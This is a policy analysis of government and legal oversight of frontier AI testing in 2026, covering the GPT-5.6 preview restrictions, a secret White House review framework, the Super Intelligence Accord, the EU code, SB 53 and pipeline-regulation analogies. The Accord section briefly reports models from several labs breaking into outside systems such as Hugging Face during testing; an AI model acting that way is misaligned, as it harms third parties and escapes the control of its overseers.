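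OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked it to limit the model's launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on June 24 that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period".

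Two days later, OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but hadn't expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7, OpenAI announced that it would make the model available to everyone from July 9.

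The parties disagree about how much control the government had. Altman's memo refers to approval. OpenAI's public announcement says only that it had shared the customers' names with the government, and the company described sending names and getting feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). In July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and added that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models (Axios, *Scoop*, July 8, 2026).

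Whether or not "voluntary" is the right word, the request changed what OpenAI did. The company said publicly that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, which it would have had little reason to say if the plan had been its own. This is stronger evidence of an effect on a release than anything in the published accounts of earlier government testing.

The effect was probably small, though. General release came 13 days after the preview began, and the government may not have caused all of that delay. OpenAI had expected some staggering of the release, and it planned two more weeks of human testers attacking its safeguards before the wider launch. It may have planned those tests to fill the time or wanted them anyway.

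It's also unclear whether the delay made GPT-5.6 any safer. Neither the government nor OpenAI has described a flaw that CAISI found in those two weeks and OpenAI then fixed. The government seems to have acted because of the model's general abilities, which a source compared to those of Anthropic's Mythos. Even if CAISI found nothing important and the model didn't improve, the delay gave officials some reassurance and a few companies a head start on defense.

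### A framework that companies couldn't copy

The White House said on August 3 that it had completed the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, officials went over the final version with companies at the White House. They didn't let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies have had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (September 9, 2026).

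What the public knows about the framework comes from anonymous sources. Most of these details appear in Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*:

- It covers closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer keeps to itself, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a risk to national security. It doesn't clearly define either condition.
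- Developers should submit a version as close to launch as possible.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees' access is limited.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

The vague definition is odd because the order had called for a precise, though classified, threshold. A source told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies they would know a new frontier model when they made one. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, but one that doesn't want to cooperate can decide that its model isn't state of the art, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1.

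Asking for a nearly finished model lets testers examine the safeguards that customers will get, which they couldn't do in the 2024 test of OpenAI's o1. But by then the company will have planned its launch, and fixing a serious flaw will be more disruptive than it would have been two months earlier.

The limit on employees' access could matter more than the tests. Nolan reads it as restricting how a company's own staff can use the model while the government reviews it. Developers use unreleased models in their own research, so this would make a 30-day review considerably more burdensome. The limit would also address a danger that release tests miss, since a model can do damage inside a company before any customer has it.

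The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and expressly avoids restricting them after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and their developers were unlikely to volunteer for an American review, so the program loses few Chinese participants by excluding them. But the exclusion also lets an American developer avoid the framework by publishing a model's weights.

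Developers of open models don't necessarily welcome this. Some told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. This fits club theory, since a developer that can't join doesn't get the reputational benefit of the program's name, however carefully it tests its models.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites Semafor's reporting that officials had generally excluded small and open-source developers from the discussions. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points out that companies that officials hadn't briefed would have a complicated choice about whether to opt in, because they would be promising to follow rules they hadn't read.

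A White House official defended the decision not to publish the framework, saying that the government doesn't have to "broadcast" information to everyone just because it is unclassified. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). On September 9, a coalition of 28 groups, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump to release the framework. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), they accepted that the government may need to withhold some parts, but asked for the standards, requirements and structure. The White House still hadn't published any of the framework the next day, CBS News reported.

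### Who has taken part?

There is no public list of the companies or models in the program. The best substitutes are CAISI's testing agreements, press reports of who attended the August 4 meeting, and the signatures on a later pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence:

| Company | Had a CAISI agreement in May | Reportedly at the August 4 meeting | Signed the September Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
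| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | Not named | Yes |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | Yes |

The companies at the August meeting agreed to the framework, according to Nolan, so uptake among the leading American developers looks high. But a company that agreed to the framework hasn't necessarily submitted a model. The clearest public examples of early access from that summer, GPT-5.6 and 3.5 Flash Cyber, both came before the framework was finished. Google said on July 21 that it had made 3.5 Flash Cyber available to the government before release.

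Meta is the hardest company to classify. In May, it was the largest American developer of advanced models without a CAISI agreement. By the end of September, it had attended the meeting and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had signed the Accord. Neither step required Meta to give the government a model, so they show that it had become more willing to be associated with the government's efforts, but not that it had accepted government tests.

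### The September Accord

Political pressure grew over the summer because several companies' models had reached outside systems during tests. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models became public in July, and Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three companies. Days later, the White House announced that its framework was complete (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The June order had already set the deadline, so the incidents didn't cause the framework, but they did expose a gap in it. The models had done the damage during testing, before any release, and the framework had no process for companies to report such incidents publicly. Meta disclosed a similar incident in August, and Anthropic disclosed another in September.

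On September 29 Trump and leaders of six companies signed the two-page Accord. The six companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day.) As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of protection:

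1. Internal controls monitor the model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should ensure that models don't break into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

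The Accord covers more dangers than the June order and applies to training as well as release. Its auditors have a more useful job than Responsible Care's early reviewers, who only checked that a company had a plan. But the Accord doesn't define what it means for a control to be "working", so one auditor could reasonably pass a control that another would fail.

The auditors report their findings to the company's own board. None of the four layers involves reporting to the public, so a researcher scoring the signatories, as Wang and colleagues did for the 2023 pledge, would have even less information. No layer requires a company to give the government a model or to delay a release after a bad result.

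The Accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. As of November 8, his administration hadn't explained how it would monitor whether they did. The signatories accept that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, and they agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

On October 9, ten days after the Accord, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. That demand is stricter than anything in the Accord, but it isn't clear what would happen to a company that ignored it.

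### When the government asked for less testing

The administration also asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI before release. On October 11 the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed this decision, according to a Reuters story in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately commented.

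The request might explain why Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI in September. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 with a system card that included UK AISI's test results, so either the request came after that testing or OpenAI didn't follow it. We can't tell which, because Reuters' account doesn't give the date of the request.

If Anthropic held back because of the request, informal pressure from one government reduced the testing done by another. That would be a loss, because UK AISI had found serious flaws in earlier models. A company that wants good relations with Washington may do what officials ask whether or not doing so makes a model safer.

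Britain's place in the American program was also uncertain. When officials presented the framework in August, it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The October reversal let developers work with UK AISI again but didn't require them to.

### CAISI loses its public voice

CAISI has stopped publishing its own reports, which would be the obvious source of evidence about the program, and Congress began asking why in August. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press investigation from November 8, also found that the center had no permanent head. A director appointed in April left within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of the center's parent institute now runs it as well. By November it had a new name, the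 Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

Two former officials told the AP that the government had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear politics could influence the center's findings, or that officials could soften them to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

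The two former officials spoke anonymously, and the AP doesn't report that anyone has changed a test result. Still, the arrangement creates a risk that the White House will play down a flaw in a favored company's model or exaggerate one in the model of a company it dislikes. Published reports would help outsiders notice either. Without them, even an honest center would have trouble proving its independence.

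The June order gave CISA a role in designing the benchmark and the framework, but the agency was not on the White House's AI task force, according to Geller (2026) in *As the White House touts its AI task force*. Experts told Geller that this could make it harder for the task force to work with companies that run critical infrastructure. On November 23, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that Clayton would temporarily run the office, one of the two that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, on top of his intelligence and AI duties. Because the program's rules are secret and its terms undefined, a change of officials can change its policy.

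### Did pressure make the program binding?

Several critics argue the government has created a licensing system without admitting it. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls it "a backdoor licensing regime" that repurposes existing legal powers. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, says the country has had informal licensing since Anthropic's Mythos, with no consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, made a similar complaint about the August framework.

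June's events give this argument some force. In the earlier payoff model, a developer that refuses to join a program pays a cost P, and the export controls on Anthropic suggested that P could be very large. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, while OpenAI's restricted preview lasted 13. Suppose that each day without a general release costs a company the same amount, and that refusing the government's request risks a 19-day withdrawal. Accepting the preview is then cheaper if the chance of a withdrawal is above

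13 / 19 ≈ 68%

The real figure would be lower, because a preview still brings in some customers and avoids cutting off people who already depend on the model. OpenAI only needed to think that export controls were a serious possibility.

But OpenAI probably had other reasons besides fear of the government. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. OpenAI also said it considered a short preview the best route to a wide release, and it wanted to influence the framework that officials were still writing. A company might accept a two-week delay for those reasons even without a threat.

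The argument also relies heavily on events from one month. Public accounts of later releases don't describe the government approving customers again, and OpenAI attributed the slower release of GPT-6 Astra to its own safeguards. The government may have made its requests less publicly, or stopped making them once it had a framework.

The evidence suggests that in June a developer had good reason to think refusing a request would hurt it, and that OpenAI acted accordingly. It is not strong enough to call the program a license. Such pressure can produce results quickly, but those results depend on what officials want. The same administration used it to restrict GPT-5.6 and to keep models away from British testers.

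### Can anyone tell whether companies comply?

The coalition that wrote to Trump was more worried about accountability. The government knows whether a developer gave it a model, so it can judge that part of compliance, but outsiders can't. If a developer made three covered models in a year and submitted two, one for 30 days and the other for five, an outsider wouldn't know how many of its models were covered, how many it had submitted or how long the government had them. Even with those numbers, the outsider couldn't tell whether five days was a breach, because the order sets only a maximum period.

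The public also can't check whether officials protect developers' secrets and limit their own access to 30 days, as they are supposed to. If officials found a dangerous flaw and the developer released the model anyway, people outside the process might never learn of it.

It is reasonable to keep the benchmark secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to score below the threshold without making them less dangerous. But the government could still name the models it has tested and say how long it had access to each one. Google has already announced that it gave the government early access to a model, so the fact that a model was reviewed can't be very sensitive.

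Secrecy also strengthens the informal pressure. A company that doesn't know the threshold can't easily show that its model is below it, and a company that objects to a request can't point to a public rule that officials have broken. Outsiders know about the restrictions on GPT-5.6 largely because of leaks and because OpenAI chose to announce and criticize them.

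## What happens when a voluntary promise becomes legally enforceable?

Legal duties have done much better than voluntary requests at getting every company to write a plan or admit an inspector, but it is harder to show that they have made anything safer. American pipelines are a useful case because one agency oversaw the same companies, first with guidelines and then with binding orders.

### Pipelines before and after the Colonial attack

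The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) took charge of pipeline security in 2001. It could have issued binding rules but instead wrote voluntary guidelines with the industry's help. Jack Fox, who ran its pipeline program until 2016, defended that choice to *The Washington Post*, in an article that Stars and Stripes (2021) republished. He said that one phone call could get a company to change something by the next day.

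TSA told Senator Maria Cantwell that 80% of the 23 operators it reviewed in fiscal year 2018 fully complied with the guidelines, according to her letter for the Senate Commerce Committee (2021). But a security consultant told the *Post* that many of the assessors knew little about cybersecurity, accepted general answers and didn't follow up.

GAO auditors reported bigger problems in 2018. TSA had gone more than five years without tracking whether companies acted on the recommendations from these reviews. TSA also inspected individual facilities but let each company decide which ones were critical. Operators of at least 34 of the 100 highest-risk pipeline systems said they had no critical facilities. OpenAI had similar discretion when it decided that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and didn't need a system card.

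In 2020, TSA first asked to review the computer systems of Colonial Pipeline, a major supplier of fuel to the East Coast. The company never refused, but it put the review off, citing an office move and the pandemic. In late March 2021, the two sides tentatively discussed holding it in mid-May. On May 7, Colonial discovered that criminals had locked up its business computers and were demanding a ransom. It shut down the whole pipeline, and the Southeast ran short of gasoline.

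The review might not have prevented the attack. Colonial said it had hired four outside firms to assess its security over the previous four years, and the criminals still got in. But the agency could not require Colonial to set a date for the review. A government tester is in the same position when its access depends on a developer's goodwill.

TSA issued its first binding directive three weeks after the attack. Operators of critical pipelines had to report cyberattacks, name a security coordinator, and compare their defenses with the guidelines. A second directive, in July, required specific protections, a recovery plan, and a yearly review of each operator's system design, much like the review Colonial had postponed.

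TSA's head told Cybersecurity Dive that every critical operator had responded to the first directive. The second directive took longer. Gorman and Lorincz (2024) told Congress in *Impacts of Emergency Authority Cybersecurity Regulations on the Transportation Sector* that TSA had approved every pipeline operator's security plan and finished all the initial inspections by May 2024. By October, it had also approved 99% of the operators' plans for testing their defenses.

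A 2023 audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, summarized by HSToday, found that several critical operators had missed at least one requirement of the July directive. TSA had sent warnings and agreed on action plans, but it couldn't easily tell the auditors which requirements were still unmet because it had no formal system for tracking them. GAO had found much the same failing under the voluntary program, so gaining the power to enforce the requirements had not fixed TSA's record-keeping.

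TSA also wrote its first rules badly. Gorman and Lorincz, both TSA officials, admitted that the early directives were too prescriptive and made it harder for companies to respond to new threats. In 2022 the agency switched to setting outcomes and letting operators choose how to achieve them. It could switch quickly because it was using emergency powers. A permanent rule has taken much longer. TSA had aimed to finish one by September 2024, but GAO reports that the agency did not publish even a proposal until that November. A TSA filing (2026) shows that the agency was still collecting security plans under the directives in January 2026.

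These figures count plans and inspections, so they don't show whether pipelines are harder to break into. Some companies would have improved their defenses after Colonial even if TSA had done nothing. But the law clearly changed participation. The directives stopped companies from postponing reviews indefinitely, which the guidelines had allowed.

### A voluntary code attached to a legal duty

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Developers of the most advanced models must tell the European Commission about them and must assess and reduce the severe risks the models pose. The Act describes these duties in general terms, and a code of practice written by independent experts explains in more detail how to meet them.

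Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while other companies have to prove it some other way, with more paperwork and less certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. In the earlier payoff model, these benefits make not signing less attractive.

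Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies signed at first. The Commission later listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others are small firms, and the safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, so which companies signed matters more than how many did. No major Chinese developer is on the list.

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It therefore has to find another way of showing that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign at all. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in a statement that the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", Euronews (2025) reported. Meta still has to obey the Act, so its refusal changed how it must prove compliance, not whether it must comply.

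For the first year, the Commission's AI Office could only talk to developers informally. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, access models to run its own tests, and order a company to reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also fine a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million. The Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information, and it can keep a model off the European market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

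The AI Office doesn't seem to be in a hurry to use these powers. Its staff have held technical discussions with developers since 2025, and the European Commission still describes those discussions as its "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance. They resemble the cooperative testing that produced many fixes in Britain and America, except that European officials can now demand a better answer when a developer gives an unsatisfactory one.

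The EU code has probably affected developers' safety documents. xAI missed two voluntary deadlines for its safety framework, then published it in August 2025. It had agreed to sign the code's safety chapter on July 31, and the Act's duties began two days later. The timing could be a coincidence, but a legal duty is a plausible reason for xAI to have finished the document.

There is less sign of an effect on testing. Apollo Research had only three days with GPT-6 Astra, far short of the code's 20 business days, even though OpenAI released the model a month after the AI Office got its enforcement powers. This isn't necessarily a breach, since OpenAI's own staff may have tested the model for much longer. But the code hasn't made long outside access routine. The Commission says the discussions are meant to improve how developers assess and reduce risks, but it doesn't identify a launch that anyone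 delayed.

### Laws that hold a company to its own framework

In California and New York, by contrast, the company writes the promise and the state can punish the company for breaking it.

California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the day it releases the model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

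New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and after amendments it closely follows the California law. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York can't enforce it until it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that ban.

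SB 53 would have made some of the excuses companies gave in 2025 harder to use. Google excused its late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the release experimental. If the model was above the law's computing threshold, a report that late would now risk a penalty. The law also uses that threshold to define a frontier model, instead of leaving the definition to each company. But researchers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computing, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold.

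The law doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, and it doesn't require a company to delay a release unless the company's own framework does. It can therefore hold a company to a strong promise only if the company chose to make one.

The penalties are also small. Full testing cost $60 million in the payoff model, so a developer that skipped it would still save $59 million after paying a $1 million penalty, even if the state was certain to catch it. Prosecutors might count several violations, but the total would probably remain well below a large European fine. SB 53 relies mainly on the embarrassment of breaking a law and on making companies publish enough for others to notice a violation.

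In an early dispute under SB 53, the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework seemed to require for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this, saying its framework required those safeguards only if the model could also act on its own over long periods, but it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. SB 53 turned what would have been an argument about whether OpenAI had kept a voluntary commitment into an accusation of lawbreaking, which gave OpenAI a reason to clarify the text. However, only the attorney general can seek a penalty.

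CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on regulation that requires developers to write and publish safety frameworks. The effect on publication is the easiest to see, because a company covered by the law can no longer choose to publish nothing. The effect on testing is harder to isolate. Anthropic uses outside testers under a compliance framework that serves both SB 53 and the EU code, but it used them before either existed. None of the 2026 release delays is clearly linked to the state laws.

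### When a broken promise is a deceptive claim

A company can face legal action for lying about a test even where no law requires the test. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. A developer could be breaking the law if it told customers it tested every model for biological dangers and then skipped the tests on one. It would be much harder to bring a case against a developer that said only that it took safety seriously, because nobody could prove the statement false.

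In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could be expensive and might lead the company to change how it designs its models.

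That warning is the closest thing so far to evidence of an effect, but it concerns the future. The FTC has been gathering evidence, and a subpoena doesn't mean that a company misled anyone. Anthropic delayed training its next model a month later, but Amodei gave other reasons, and the company faced several pressures at once.

The inquiry could still matter a good deal, because an FTC order could turn one developer's vague promise into a specific duty that lasts for years. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Instead, it usually gets an order telling the company to stop, often with requirements for outside assessments, and it can seek penalties if the company violates the order.

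Subpoenas also let the FTC compare a company's public statements with its internal test results and emails. Almost every study of voluntary AI testing has been limited by a lack of such access. Wang and colleagues, for example, could give a company credit only for what it had published. The public would learn what the FTC found only if the agency brought a case or published its findings.

### Do companies promise less when the law can hold them to it?

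A common objection to enforcement is that it punishes the companies that promise the most. If a broken promise can lead to a fine, a company's lawyers will tell it to promise less, and the public may lose commitments that the company would mostly have kept.

Some evidence suggests that companies are less willing to make promises that can be legally enforced. Fear of lawsuits kept several Canadian chemical companies from signing their industry's statement of policy. Meta signed the White House pledge in 2023, the Seoul commitments in 2024 and the Super Intelligence Accord in 2026, none of which had legal penalties, but it declined to sign the EU code, which was tied to a law. On February 24, 2026, less than two months after SB 53 began to require companies to follow their frameworks, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

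The Anthropic example is weaker evidence than it appears, because the company gave other reasons for the change and OpenAI had loosened its own framework in April 2025, before California passed the law. Companies were evidently backing away from burdensome promises regardless of the law. Most of the leading Western developers also signed the EU code despite the legal consequences, presumably because they would have had the same duties without it.

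It also matters whether a weaker promise leads to weaker conduct. Suppose a developer would like to advertise 20 days of outside testing for each model but is really willing to provide eight. The numbers below are invented, but they show what might happen under three sets of rules:

| Rule | Days promised | Days provided |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can enforce the promise | 20 | 8 |
| The law enforces whatever the company promises | 10 | 10 |
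| The law enforces the promise and sets a minimum of 15 days | 15 | 15 |

Under the second rule, companies promise half as much testing time, but testers get two more days. Someone who read only the companies' documents would think the law had backfired. The law could also reduce testing time. A company might promise five days to be safe and then provide only five, because its employees and the press could no longer hold it to a more ambitious promise.

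A legal minimum reduces this danger because a company can't protect itself by going below it. The EU code comes closer to setting one than SB 53 does. The objection applies most to the FTC's rules, which punish false claims but not low standards, so a company's safest response is to stop making specific claims. SB 53 prevents large developers from doing this by requiring them to publish a framework and a report on each model.

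Companies can also respond by dividing their promises between documents. Anthropic keeps its framework for legal compliance separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy and the accompanying non-binding safety goals. This could be a sensible compromise, because the law enforces the minimum and the company can still announce more ambitious goals without risking a lawsuit. But readers have to check which document a promise comes from before relying on it.

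### What Congress might require

As of early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, and none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They would change testing in different ways:

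| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who would test models** | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent organizations | Independent organizations |
| **What a release would require** | Meeting safety standards set by the government | Government approval | No binding federal safety standard |
| **Main sponsor** | Rep. Don Beyer | Sen. Adam Schiff | Rep. Lori Trahan |

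The MONITOR Act would create an open licensing system, replacing the informal one that critics accused the Trump administration of running in June. Developers might prefer an open system to a secret framework because they would at least know when they needed permission.

The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, goes furthest. Its evaluators would test a model before the company's own staff could use it, and again before release. They would see a dangerous model much earlier than CAISI does now, and the company couldn't end their access by declining to cooperate. Developers would also be liable if their models took unintended actions against other people. This would give a developer more reason to run a test that costs it 60 and prevents harm of 500 to strangers, because the developer would bear some of the 500 itself.

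The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. But most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to come into force, long enough for several new generations of models. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. TSA's experience suggests that the government may rely mainly on such powers for years.

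The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft included a voluntary federal testing program and a three-year block on state laws about developing AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but argued that overriding the state laws would make it do more harm than good. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that the version Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July required independent audits and public reports. Obernolte hasn't formally joined the revised bill. The SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, is the only one of the three with support from both parties.

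Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are today. The Next Web reported that the bill would let the government block a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent. A company that expects regulation has good reason to help write it, and Anthropic's draft suggests that a compulsory program can be weaker than the voluntary pressure it replaces.

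Supporters of binding rules wanted more than a duty to publish. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for government-set standards and compulsory, independent audits. They welcomed the companies' voluntary steps toward openness but wrote that those steps "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

Meanwhile, the White House has been tightening its own voluntary arrangements. Its AI task force gave frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. The September Accord had already asked for independent auditors but set no legal penalty for not hiring them. Outsiders can judge compliance only if the companies or the task force announce which developers have hired auditors.

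## Which design features go with real compliance?

Voluntary programs tend to do better when participants have a specific duty, an outsider checks whether they meet it, and failing to meet it has consequences. The evidence comes mostly from environmental programs, and researchers have rarely been able to test one feature at a time. Even the better programs have usually changed participants' behavior by only a few percent.

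In *Voluntary Environmental Programs*, Coglianese and Borck (2009) judge a program by its total effect, which depends on how many companies join and how much the average member changes. A program in which 1,000 companies each cut pollution by 10 tons achieves as much as one in which 100 companies each cut it by 100 tons. A feature that makes members comply can therefore reduce the total effect if it drives enough companies away.

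### What comparisons of programs have found

The EPA's 33/50 program, which ran from 1991 to 1995, is among the most studied voluntary programs. It aimed to cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Companies that joined didn't have to set a numerical target, and they could drop out without a penalty. The EPA gave them certificates and publicity for taking part. The EPA reported that the program had reached its 50% goal in 1994, a year early.

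Khanna and Damon (1999) studied chemical companies in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* and corrected for differences between those that joined the program and those that didn't. They found that it cut participants' toxic releases by about 28% in its first three years, according to Coglianese and Nash (2016) in *Motivating Without Mandates*.

Later research makes that figure look too high. The 1988 baseline let companies claim credit for cuts they had made before the program existed, and a 2007 study that Coglianese and Nash cite found that most of the cuts predated it. Two of the chemicals also damaged the ozone layer, so companies had to phase them out under the Montreal Protocol anyway. When Gamper-Rabindran excluded them, the benefit in the chemical industry disappeared.

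Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, compared 2,034 plants owned by 197 companies that had joined the EPA's 33/50 program. Plants that had made their own commitments to the EPA cut their releases no faster than the others. This is weaker evidence against the program than it seems, because a company that joined might have cut pollution at all its plants, and the comparison would miss that. Bi and Khanna found in *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) that participants cut their releases significantly faster than non-participants. The program may well have had some effect, but probably much less than 28%.

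Climate Wise, an EPA program that started in 1993, required even less. Companies estimated their greenhouse gas emissions, chose how to cut them and reported their progress. In *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US*, Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (2007) matched 377 of the 671 participants with census records covering 2,311 plants. The only clear change was a 3% to 5% rise in the plants' electricity costs, which disappeared after two years.

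The Energy Department's register of greenhouse gas reductions did slightly better, although it offered companies less help. Participants' electricity costs fell by 4% to 8% and stayed lower for at least three years. But the researchers could match only 83 participants with census records, so one or two large companies could have influenced the result.

Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?* compares programs in the United States, Europe and Japan. In the energy and climate programs, the effect on participants ranged from zero to 10% and was typically closer to 5%. Climate Wise and a German industry pledge had the weakest incentives and the weakest results. German cement makers improved their fuel efficiency no faster under the pledge than they had over the previous two decades.

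Denmark had much stronger incentives. It refunded nearly all of an energy tax to heavy users that signed an efficiency agreement. These companies had to complete a verified energy audit and then, within three years, carry out every measure that would pay for itself quickly enough. Any that failed to do so had to repay the whole refund. Studies of these agreements found reductions of 2% to 8%, though the higher figure comes from a small sample.

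A broader comparison also favors stricter programs. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024) combined 103 studies of 23 programs and found that programs with more rigorous internal rules did more to improve participants' environmental and financial performance. However, this comparison includes only 23 programs, and the rigorous ones may also differ from the lax ones in other ways, such as the industries they cover.

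### The nuclear industry inspects itself

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Membership is voluntary, but *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs. INPO's staff inspect the plants and share what they learn with other members. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a government commission suggested INPO as a model for self-policing in the oil industry, to supplement government oversight, not replace it. *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*, in Oil & Gas Journal, reports that INPO was then inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months.

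The head of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, says INPO's inspections are far more intrusive than the NRC's. Utilities accept them partly because an accident at one plant could ruin the whole industry. According to an NRC document, the utilities gave INPO ample authority to press individual members to change.

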